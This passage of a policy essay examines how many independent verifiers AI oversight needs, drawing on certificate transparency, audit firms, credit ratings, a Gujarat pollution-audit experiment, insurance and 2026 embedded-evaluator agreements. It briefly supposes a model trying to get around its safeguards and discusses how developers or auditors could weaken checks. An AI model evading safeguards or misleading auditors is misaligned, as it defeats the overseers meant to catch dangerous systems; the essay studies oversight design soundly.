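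*Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* (Valsorda, 2026), a discussion started in April 2026, lists eight operators: Google, DigiCert, Sectigo, Cloudflare, Let's Encrypt, Geomys, IPng and TrustAsia. An operator can be small, as IPng's *Certificate Transparency* lists three people who run its logs. The rule has therefore kept a place open for several parties, including very small ones, in a service that one company could easily have provided alone.

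But the rule guarantees only two operators, and a few still do much of the work. Valsorda found that Let's Encrypt was the only authority spreading its certificates evenly among the available logs. Most of the others mainly used logs run by Google, DigiCert and Sectigo. Much of this was habit. Google's own authority was still using software written for the old rule four years after the rule changed, and Sectigo kept a fixed list of logs that its staff edited by hand.

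DigiCert and Sectigo also each used Google's logs alongside their own. This meets Chrome's rule, which requires the two log operators to be independent of each other but not of the authority that issued the certificate, so only Google's log was an outside check. One honest log is still enough to expose a forgery, but a rule that required two AI verifiers should also require both to be independent of the developer.

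The number of operators can also fall without any of them shutting down. Operators split their logs by certificate expiry date. In early November 2025, *Call for 2027 Log Shards* (2025) reported that Sectigo ran the only logs marked as usable on Apple's list for certificates expiring in 2027. Meanwhile, Chrome was slow to approve Google's own logs for that year because someone had set a 70-day timer instead of a 30-day one (agwa.name, 2025).

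Chrome and Apple enforce the requirement for different operators through their lists of accepted logs. New operators declare to Chrome their independence from all existing ones. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* says that Chrome includes logs at its "sole discretion" and may remove any of them "at any time, and for any reason". Google is a browser maker, a certificate authority and a log operator, and it sets much of the policy for all three. It gave up the privileged place of its own logs, although nobody could have forced it to.

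The same kind of rule would strongly limit concentration among AI verifiers. If every model needed approval from exactly two verifiers with different owners, none could do more than half of all verifications, so the Nakamoto coefficient would be at least 2 and the Herfindahl index at most 5,000. Logging a certificate a second time costs almost nothing. A second AI audit would cost far more, though the developers that the FRONTIER Act covers could easily afford it. Finding a second qualified team and persuading the developer to let it in would probably be harder than paying for the audit.

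A public log could also help with AI audits. Suppose verifiers had to record each audit before starting it, with the developer's name and a hash of the model, and add the result later. A developer that failed four audits and passed the fifth could then no longer hide the failures from its customers. Several universities or governments could keep copies of the log, because they would not need to see the confidential evidence.

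### Email's unpublished lists

No browser maker or licensing office decides who may send email, but each provider has its own spam filters. Nottingham points out that the operator of a small server has little recourse if a large provider decides that its mail is unwanted.

The two sides have very unequal leverage. Suppose a large provider handles 40 percent of all mailboxes and a small one has 200 customers. If the large provider rejects the small one's mail, those 200 people can no longer write to about 40 percent of their contacts, and many will leave. If the small provider retaliates, hardly any of the large one's customers will notice.

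Organisations have responded by letting a big company handle their mail. *Who's Got Your Mail?* (Enze Liu and co-authors, 2021) identified the companies that received mail for large samples of internet domains. A handful of mail providers and hosting companies had a dominant share, which had grown over the previous four years. Spam is one reason, but these companies also offer storage, calendars and technical support.

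Large email providers now set rules for senders everywhere. Since February 2024, anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses has had to prove where the messages come from and keep spam complaints below 0.3 percent. Yahoo introduced similar rules at the same time, and Microsoft followed in 2025. These rules probably reduce fraud, but no standards body had to approve them, and senders could hardly refuse.

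When Chrome removes a certificate authority from its trusted list, it publishes its reasons and the date the removal takes effect. A small email provider may get no explanation, and find only that its customers' messages are going to spam. AI checkers could also be excluded without explanation, even if no official refused them a licence. For example, an insurer might ask for another report whenever it didn't recognise the checker's name on the first.

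### Who could keep the list for AI audits?

PGP users had to judge one another, and most people lacked the time or knowledge to do it. Web and email users have the same difficulty, so they accept whatever list comes with their browser or mail service. Customers of AI companies are no better able to assess an auditor, and AI auditing does not yet have common qualification rules to help them. Whoever supplies the list that most people use by default will have considerable power over the checkers.

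A regulator is the obvious candidate to decide which checkers count. The FRONTIER Act would give this job to the new Under Secretary for AI Security, whose decisions would have a legal basis that Chrome's lack. But the White House's treatment of CAISI shows how quickly politics can interfere, and one country need not recognize another's list.

Cloud companies most resemble browser makers because they could enforce a list of approved checkers automatically, by refusing to run any model whose hash did not match a certificate from a checker on the list. However, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop AI models, and each has invested in Anthropic, OpenAI or both. They would be approving the checkers of their own products and their competitors' products, which is a worse conflict of interest than Google has over web certificates.

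Insurers have a better reason to choose carefully, since they pay when an insured model causes damage. But they would care less about harms their policies exclude, and the damage from a catastrophe could exceed what they could pay. Small insurers might also copy the list of a large reinsurer, a company that insures insurers.

Large buyers could have a similar influence. If a defence ministry or a big bank accepted reports from only four auditors, smaller customers might adopt the same four to save themselves the work of vetting auditors. The copied root stores suggest that a hospital might then still rely on an auditor two years after the bank had dropped it, or miss a warning that the auditor was competent to test for cyberattacks but not for medical errors.

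Having several list-keepers might not give checkers more chances. Website owners want their sites to work in every major browser, so a certificate authority dropped from one important list loses most of its business. Suppose there are ten AI checkers, and a regulator, a cloud company and an insurer each independently accept eight of them. A developer that needs all three to accept its report can expect to have only about five checkers to choose from.

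The list-keepers could agree to accept any checker that one of them had approved, unless they published a reason to refuse. That would keep more checkers in business and give the excluded ones a stated reason to appeal against. But the least careful list-keeper would then admit checkers on behalf of all the others, much as the least careful certificate authority can vouch for any website.

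## Who pays and picks the checkers? Evidence from audits, ratings and inspections

In most industries, a checker on an approved list is hired by the company it checks. If this conflict of interest is what makes checkers unreliable, fifty could be as bad as four, and adding more would only give companies a wider choice of lenient ones. Accounting, medical devices, credit ratings and pollution control provide some evidence, because each has changed its number of checkers or how it pays them.

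### From eight audit firms to four

In the mid-1980s, eight accounting firms audited most large American companies. Two pairs merged in 1989 to form Ernst & Young (now EY) and Deloitte & Touche. Price Waterhouse and Coopers & Lybrand merged in 1998, which left five. Clients were expanding abroad and wanted an auditor with offices wherever they did business. Bigger firms could also spread the cost of technology and training over more audits, much as Sutton's theory predicts.

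The fifth firm, Arthur Andersen, which had once employed about 85,000 people, collapsed in 2002. It had audited Enron, an energy company that hid its debts and went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents as investigators closed in. In March 2002 prosecutors charged the whole firm with obstructing justice. Clients began leaving within weeks, and Andersen stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing remained of the firm.

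According to the Government Accountability Office, the four surviving firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audited companies responsible for 99 percent of American public companies' sales. In 2006 they audited 98 percent of public companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, but only 22 percent of those with less than $100 million. They still audit nearly all the companies in the S&P 500. A large company may have fewer than four firms to choose from, because a firm cannot audit a client for which it does certain kinds of consulting. If two of the four do such consulting for the company, only two are left, and one of those is probably its current auditor.

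If four equal firms became three, the Herfindahl index of market concentration would rise from 2,500 to 3,333, and each remaining firm would have to take on a third more work. American officials had to consider the possible loss of a firm in 2005, when KPMG admitted helping rich clients evade taxes. Prosecutors deferred the criminal case, and later dropped it, after KPMG paid $456 million and accepted an outside monitor. They acknowledged weighing the harm a conviction might do to innocent employees and to the audit market.

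Regulators elsewhere have since used penalties that hurt a firm without closing it. In 2023 Germany barred EY from taking on new listed clients for two years because of its audits of Wirecard, a payments company that had reported €1.9 billion it did not have. In 2024 China suspended PwC's main mainland firm for six months over its audits of the property developer Evergrande. A government with only three AI verifiers could impose similar limits, but all three would know that it would be reluctant to revoke a licence, because that would leave only two.

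### Two auditors for every listed company

France has required listed companies to have two auditors since 1966, and in 1984 it extended the rule to other groups that publish consolidated accounts. The auditors must come from separate firms. They divide the work, review each other's part and sign a single opinion.

France's two-auditor rule has helped keep a fifth firm, Mazars (now Forvis Mazars), large enough to audit some of the country's biggest companies. The French audit market is less concentrated than Britain's or Germany's. But the rule does not require either auditor to come from outside the Big Four, and many of the largest groups hire two Big Four firms. Denmark had a similar rule until 2005. After it ended, most listed companies eventually dropped their second auditor, and smaller audit firms lost work.

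The evidence on quality is weaker. Researchers often judge an audit by the client's *abnormal accruals*, unusually large gaps between reported profit and cash received, because managers can use them to make a company look more profitable. Francis, Richard and Vanstraelen found in 2009 that French companies with one Big Four auditor had fewer profit-raising accruals than those with none, and that those with two had fewer still. All the companies had two auditors, so this may show only that big firms were stricter. Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen studied the end of Denmark's rule and found that joint audits had cost companies more without any measurable gain in quality.

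One reason may be that joint auditors split the work instead of each doing all of it. If each misses 10 percent of the faults in its half, together they miss 10 percent. They do better only if they review each other's work carefully. If each catches half of what the other missed, together they miss 5 percent. Deng and colleagues showed in a 2014 model that pairing a large firm with a small one can even lower audit quality. Each may count on the other to do the hard work, and the client can side with the more lenient auditor.

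The client also chooses and pays both auditors. The French rule therefore shows that a government can create work for more checkers, at some cost, but not what would happen if those checkers no longer depended on the client. Likewise, a second verifier for an AI developer would add little if, like the first, it worried about losing the developer's business.

### Fewer certifiers for medical devices

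Stricter licensing can remove bad checkers, but it can also leave too few good ones. In the European Union, the manufacturer of a risky medical device needs a certificate from a *notified body*, usually a private company that a national government has approved. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, and all member states accept the certificate.

In 2010 French inspectors discovered that Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had been filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved the company's quality controls, but it announced its visits in advance, and PIP used the warning to hide the evidence. In 2012, reporters posing as the makers of an artificial hip found a certifier willing to approve it despite obvious dangers in its design.

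The European Union tightened its supervision of certifiers from 2013 and then passed a stricter law, which took effect in May 2021. Certifiers had to apply again, show more medical expertise and make unannounced visits to manufacturers.

| Date | Certifiers approved for medical devices |
|---|---|
| 2012, before the tighter supervision | More than 80 |
| 2019, under the old law | Between 50 and 60 |
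| May 2021, under the new law | About 20 |
| 2025, under the new law | About 50 |

The number of certifiers fell by about three-quarters and then more than doubled. Part of the fall had causes other than higher standards. British certifiers lost their status when Britain left the European Union, and approving each applicant took a long time. But some of the certifiers that disappeared were presumably the ones the new law was meant to remove.

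The shortage still weakened the reform. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted about 8,100 applications under the new law and received about 2,000 certificates. To keep devices available in hospitals, the European Union postponed its deadlines to 2027 and 2028, so many devices stayed on sale with certificates issued under the old rules, which had failed to stop PIP.

A strict licence for AI verifiers could cause a similar shortage, and their numbers might not recover as well as those of device certifiers did. Device certifiers had thousands of customers waiting, which made it worthwhile to meet the new standards. The FRONTIER Act would give AI verifiers about five customers. A regulator could avoid part of the problem by licensing verifiers before requiring developers to hire them.

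### How borrowers came to pay for ratings

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. John Moody began publishing ratings of railway bonds in 1909 and sold them to investors. Around 1970 the main agencies started charging the companies and governments that issue bonds. The economist Lawrence White suggests that photocopiers were one reason, because investors could copy a friend's rating manual instead of buying one.

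Issuers were willing to pay because regulators had made ratings valuable. In 1936 an American banking regulator banned banks from holding bonds rated below investment grade, according to Carrier Management (2013), an insurance trade publication. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, began using ratings in its rules on how much capital brokers must hold. At first it recognized only Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch. The Congressional Research Service (2024) reports that the SEC recognized just four more agencies in the next 25 years and never explained how to qualify. Mergers had absorbed all four into Fitch by the end of 2000.

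Congress set up a formal registration process in 2006, and ten agencies had registered by the end of 2024. The shares below come from the SEC (2025) and cover ratings outstanding at the end of 2023.

| Type of rating | Largest agency | Combined share of S&P, Moody's and Fitch | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ratings | S&P, 50.0% | 94.2% | About 3,670 |
| Government bonds | S&P, 55.2% | 98.9% | About 4,270 |
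| Corporate issuers | S&P, 43.5% | 86.4% | About 2,910 |
| Insurance companies | A.M. Best, 33.4% | 58.6% | About 2,500 |
| Asset-backed securities | Moody's, 27.5% | 67.2% | About 2,170 |

Opening the list helped newcomers only slightly. In 2007 the three big agencies had 98.8 percent of all ratings. Smaller agencies have done best in specialities, such as A.M. Best in insurance. Elsewhere, investors keep their own lists of agencies they accept. Open Banker, an opinion newsletter, points out that California's huge public pension fund accepts only the big three in several of its investment programmes, so a bond issuer has a good reason to pay one of them whatever a smaller agency offers.

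The custom of getting two ratings for each bond has also done little to help smaller agencies. S&P and Moody's both rated almost every American corporate bond that Fitch rated, because investors expected to see both names. S&P Global, S&P's parent company, says it rated about 77 percent of the American debt available for it to rate in 2024. A rule that every AI model needs two verifiers could similarly produce two dominant firms that share every client, unless someone rotates the verifiers.

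Small rating agencies can also have bad incentives. SEC staff found that one judged its analysts in a way that encouraged producing ratings as fast as possible, whatever the quality. The agency dropped the system, but the staff still saw apparent weaknesses in its controls. The SEC can investigate such problems, but the law forbids it to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them, so registration with the SEC means much less than many investors may assume.

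The change in who paid seems to have raised ratings. Moody's began charging corporate issuers in 1970 and S&P in 1974, so for a few years issuers paid one agency and investors paid the other. In a 2012 study, Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher while only Moody's charged issuers, but S&P's rose to about the same level after it began charging them too. The number of big agencies had not changed. S&P's increases were concentrated among bonds where it could expect higher fees or where the borrower was weaker, as one would expect if fees influenced ratings.

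*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two other studies with similar findings. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors, and found that the ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the team that monitored existing ratings of complex debt made more accurate judgements than the team that worked with the agency's customers.

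### Did a third rater improve ratings?

Fitch's growth let researchers test whether competition from a third rating agency would make the two established ones do better. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, made use of the fact that Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17 to 42 percent in real estate, but only from 12 to 15 percent in one large part of the transport industry. If competition improves ratings, those from S&P and Moody's should have improved more in industries like real estate. Becker and Milbourn found that they got worse on three measures:

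- S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings where Fitch had a larger share.
- Their ratings were less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded on the bonds.
- S&P's ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default.

Investors could learn much less from S&P's ratings where Fitch's share was high. Companies that S&P rated below investment grade were then only 2.2 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade, compared with 7.7 times as likely where Fitch's share was low.

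Becker and Milbourn found that ordinary accounting figures predicted default as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest as in others, which is evidence against the explanation that default was simply harder to predict there. Because Fitch tended to grow fastest where it had started small, they also estimated its later share from its 1995 share alone, so events after 1995 could not have influenced the estimate. One of their explanations, close to Strausz's argument about certifiers, is that competition gives an agency less reason to be careful because it reduces the future profits the agency would lose by ruining its reputation.

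A 2005 change to a Lehman Brothers bond index meant that a third rating could help an issuer. Lehman had classified bonds by the lower of their S&P and Moody's ratings, so a bond counted as junk if either agency rated it below investment grade. Lehman then added Fitch's ratings and used the middle of the three. If S&P and Moody's disagreed about whether a bond was investment grade, an investment-grade rating from Fitch now kept it from being classified as junk.

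Other researchers have disputed Becker and Milbourn's result. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no link between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after they accounted for unobserved differences between industries. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers government debt from 2000 to 2016, suggests that the effect depends on which competitor gains market share. S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained share but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. DBRS itself seems to have been relatively lenient. Stronger regulation reduced agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

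Competition between rating agencies may have raised standards in insurance. When S&P started rating American insurers that previously only A.M. Best had rated, Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips found that S&P required more financial strength than A.M. Best for a similar grade. Strong insurers wanted a second rating because it set them apart from weaker insurers. A safe AI developer might pay for a strict verifier for the same reason, provided customers could tell which verifiers were strict.

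The rating evidence therefore does not show that competition always makes checkers worse. But in the corporate bond market, where issuers paid all three agencies, researchers disagree about whether a third agency harmed ratings, and they have not shown that it improved them.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Duflo and colleagues tested a different remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had been required to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. Forty-two audit firms took part in the first year of the experiment, so there was no shortage of checkers. Many advocates of plural oversight would approve of the state's rules, which limited each audit team to 15 factories a year, made factories change firms after three years and allowed the state to ban auditors for false reports.

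The system still worked badly. Auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that 59 percent of factories were breaking the limit for particles in the air, but ordinary audits caught only 7 percent. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper one for a typical textile factory would cost about 40,000. Some auditors had apparently skipped some of the measurements.

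The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. Duflo and colleagues randomly put about half of them under new rules and left the rest under the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | A random draw |
| Who paid | The factory | A central fund |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Re-checks | Very few | 20% of readings, without warning |
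| Pay for accuracy | None | Added in the second year |

Engineering colleges did the re-checks, usually within about ten days of the audit. They were not allowed to audit the factories in the experiment, so they had no business to lose by contradicting the auditors. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

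Under the old rules, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a factory within the pollution limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Factories' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest factories, which the state was most likely to punish, cleaned up.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and these firms reported more truthfully when the factory did not pay them. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. This is the strongest evidence that incentives can matter more than how many checkers there are or who they are.

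The experiment doesn't show which change helped most, because Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three together. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe, and if factories still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Some evidence, though not from random assignment, suggests that the accuracy payments improved results further.

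Gujarat's pollution regulator later adopted part of the scheme. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network to which Duflo and colleagues belong, says that new guidelines in 2015 required random assignment. 3ie, which helped fund the research, notes that the regulator's leaders had approved changes in 2012, so even a willing government took about three years to issue the new rules.

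AI audits are harder to re-check than measurements of chimney smoke. An engineer can return to a chimney and repeat the measurement with the same instrument, but two good AI evaluators may reach different conclusions about whether a model would help a terrorist. A regulator could re-check the parts with clearer answers, such as whether the verifier ran the tests it reported and whether the scores were right. Re-checking a random sample works less well when there are few audits. If the regulator re-checks a fifth of them, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89 percent chance of having at least one re-checked, while an auditor who falsifies two has a 36 percent chance. With five developers, the regulator would probably have to re-check every audit.

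### A clearinghouse for AI audits

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, published in September 2026, proposes a scheme similar to Gujarat's. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to accredit AI auditors and match them with developers. Developers that opted in would pay fees to the clearinghouse, which would use the money to support the auditors.

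This would take away much of a developer's power over its auditor. If one of five accredited auditors is lenient, a developer that can choose will pick that auditor every year. If the clearinghouse draws at random, the developer has a 20 percent chance of getting the lenient auditor in any year and about a 1 in 3,000 chance of getting it five years in a row. Steady funding could also help new auditors survive until they have a reputation. The clearinghouse would have to balance randomness against relevant experience, because a purely random draw might send a biology specialist to test hacking skills.

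How the clearinghouse paid auditors would also matter. In *Both eyes open*, Bova (2024) uses game theory to model governments that want better AI audits but cannot tell good auditors from bad ones. In this model, rewarding auditors mainly for catching unsafe behaviour fails, much as in the verifier's dilemma. Developers behave safely when they know they face a good auditor, so that auditor earns too little to cover its costs. Bova recommends paying auditors unless evidence emerges that they missed something they should have found. This only works if the government can find such evidence, which again means re-checks. The model's results were the same with 50 auditors as with about 10.

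The clearinghouse would centralize access to work, recognition and much of the funding, so a developer that could no longer influence its auditor would have reason to try to influence the clearinghouse instead. Because the fees are voluntary, the developer could threaten to leave. If five developers each paid $20 million a year, one departure would cut the budget by a fifth, and several could leave together if they disliked a new test. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which has overseen American financial auditors since 2002, is safer from this threat because the law requires public companies to fund it.

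Confidential information can also leak from a central body, as it did from that board. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, with help from people it had hired from the board and from an employee still working there. KPMG staff then went back over the paperwork for some of those audits. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Surprise re-checks are useful only if auditors don't know in advance what will be re-checked. An AI clearinghouse could face the same problem, because it would probably recruit from the same few firms as the auditors it oversaw. It could avoid having a list to leak by drawing the names of models for re-checking at the last moment.

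Political control would be harder to prevent. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, and partly for that reason it wants private auditors under government oversight. But the White House replaced CAISI's director in April 2026, and a president who could similarly dismiss the clearinghouse's leaders could influence which auditors it accredited. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests a pooled fund under an independent manager instead. That would give the White House less control over the money, though companies would still supply it and the fund could not make them take part.

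Developers might not need to corrupt anyone if they could narrow what auditors check. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about industry influence on AI rules, and 15 mentioned companies' ability to set the agenda. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* uses New York City as a warning. The city passed a law in 2021 requiring audits of AI hiring tools, but it apparently covered too little to change employers' behaviour much. If a clearinghouse left deception out of its standard audit, assigning auditors at random would make them equally independent, but they still would not look for deception.

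Publishing every assignment, every fee and every change to the standard audit would make capture easier to notice. A separate body should do the re-checks, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, so that the clearinghouse could not hide its own mistakes. The Gujarat experiment did not test whether such protections would last, because researchers ran the random draw with money raised for the study and had no reason to favour any factory.

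Congress has previously been reluctant to stop companies from choosing their own checkers. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to rate complex debt, but in the final law Congress asked the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* lists the resulting report, from December 2012, but no assignment system followed.

### Making insurers pay for mistakes

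*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published by both AI Frontiers and the legal research institute LawAI, objects that developers would normally choose and pay their own verifiers under both the FRONTIER Act and Connecticut's pilot, which may approve up to five verifiers. The article proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. A developer could still shop around for an insurer, but an insurer that went easy on a dangerous model would risk its own money. The insurer would therefore want an honest evaluation, and could hire an evaluator that answered to it instead of to the developer.

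Insurers sometimes reduce risks that their customers neglect. LawAI gives the example of fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects the neighbours, so its owner receives only part of the benefit. A company that insures the whole street receives much more of that benefit, so it has more reason to insist on precautions.

Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. It took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify customers' security, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Insurers learned to price the risk of an attack but not to make customers reduce it. With AI, they often cannot see which models a customer uses or whether its safeguards exist. If insurance were mandatory, insurers would therefore need access rights like those the FRONTIER Act would give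 verifiers.

Insurers would also have to be willing to sell the cover. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* describes reports that AIG and two other insurers asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI mistakes. If few companies offered cover, developers would have little choice of insurer, and one insurer's view of a model could determine whether it could be released.

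Insurance for nuclear power has already centralized. American reactor operators have had to carry liability cover since 1957, and a single pool of insurers now provides the first $500 million for each plant. The operators share responsibility for a further layer, and the law limits their total liability. The insurers formed a pool because no single company wanted to bear the risk of a meltdown, and they could do the same for catastrophic AI risk.

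Catastrophe bonds could spread AI risk across thousands of investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes a bond that pays investors interest in normal years but takes their money if a defined AI disaster occurs. The bond's price would fall if investors thought a developer had become more dangerous, but few of them could examine a model themselves. Investors in hurricane bonds rely largely on risk estimates from a few modelling companies, one of which belongs to Moody's.

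The limit of the policy also affects how much checking an insurer will pay for. Suppose a disaster would cause $200 billion in damage and a thorough programme of checks would cut its yearly probability from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The checks would save society an average of $1 billion a year. An insurer with a $10 billion policy would save only $50 million, so it would not pay for them if they cost $100 million. If the policy covered only $1 billion, the insurer would save $5 million and might pay for little more than a basic audit. A developer that wanted weaker checks could therefore lobby whoever set the minimum cover rather than the insurer.

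## How many outside evaluators can work inside AI companies?

An insurer that wanted an honest evaluation would still need an evaluator whom the developer would let in. Much of the best evidence about an AI model is in training records, internal logs and staff conversations that outsiders never see. A company might show these to one or two groups it trusts and refuse everyone else. Access would then be concentrated, no matter how many evaluators were licensed or who paid them. In autumn 2026, two leading developers began letting outside evaluators in, which provides some early evidence about how many they will accept.

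### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about one AI system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation.

| Level | What the auditor can assess | Status in January 2026 |
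|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, with much of the information coming from the company | Best existing practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more confidential information and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The same range of risks, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Whether the company is deceiving the auditor about anything significant | Not yet feasible |

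Suppose a developer says that its model has never tried to get around its safeguards. An auditor could accept the developer's summary of the logs or search the logs directly. To rule out deception, the auditor would also have to confirm that no logs were missing, which means learning what every computing cluster was doing and who could delete its records. By then the auditor would know enough to be very useful to a competitor or a hacker, so the developer has more reason to limit the number of auditors as audits become more thorough.

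The necessary skills also become harder to find. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and suggest that organisations form consortia if none has all of it. They also want people to wait before moving between AI companies and audit firms. These cooling-off periods protect independence, but they temporarily exclude some of the people who know the systems best. Because a change to a model can make an audit misleading within days or weeks, Brundage and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring, which occupies evaluators for much longer than a single review.

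### From pledges to deadlines

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company with access close to that of its own staff. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedding evaluators and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman promised on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

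On September 18 more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They welcomed the pledges and asked every frontier company to embed several organisations with expertise in different risks and to let them say publicly where they disagreed. Evaluators would have the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, and the company could redact their reports only for reasons such as security, privacy or intellectual property. Some signatories work for evaluators, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio, so they had a professional interest in the outcome.

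President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Elon Musk's xAI, which a later White House statement lists as SpaceX. Microsoft was not among them, although its chief executive had supported embedding earlier that month. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up:

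1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also checks them.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

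According to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), by October 15 Anthropic had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. It was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI followed on November 16, signing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

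The accord had set no dates. On December 3 the White House announced that all six companies would hire an external auditor by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The commitment is still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. No company appears to have named a new auditor in the first few days after the announcement. OpenAI may not need to, since it presented its November agreements as fulfilling the accord.

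### Seven agreements, six evaluators

The agreements differ considerably in what evaluators can see and publish.

| Company | Evaluator | Access | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six staff, with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | None, apart from free AI use | METR publishes; Anthropic can redact but not veto |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
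| Anthropic | Accenture | Comparable to an employee's | Anthropic pays | No agreed standard |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Unclear | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI | METR | Saved versions and records of its largest reinforcement learning run | No cash, under METR's usual policy | Unclear |
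| OpenAI | Goodfire | Models' internal workings | Unclear | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Some internal resources, depending on the assessment | Unclear | Unclear |
| Google, Meta, NVIDIA, xAI | None apparent by December 6 | | | |

Reinforcement learning is training by trial, error and reward. The terms of METR's arrangement with Anthropic come partly from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). The table excludes government testers, such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

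METR is the only evaluator working with both companies. If every agreement counts equally, METR has two-sevenths of the market and each of the other five has one-seventh. That gives a Nakamoto coefficient of 3 and a Herfindahl index of about 1,840, just above the American threshold for a highly concentrated market.

The result depends on who counts as an independent evaluator. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has funded Apollo Research, SecureBio and the organisation that METR split from.

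| How one counts | Separate evaluators | Herfindahl index | Nakamoto coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven agreements | 6 | 1,840 | 3 |
| Leaving out Goodfire | 5 | 2,220 | 3 |
| Treating METR, Apollo and SecureBio as one | 4 | 3,880 | 1 |

The last row is too harsh, because an old grant does not let a funder dictate an evaluator's findings. But the row would be more realistic if the three groups expected to need that funder's money again.

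The market is only months old and the sample is very small, so these figures don't establish a trend. A single contract could change the index substantially. It would rise to about 2,190 if Google also hired METR, or fall to about 1,560 if Google hired an evaluator new to the market.

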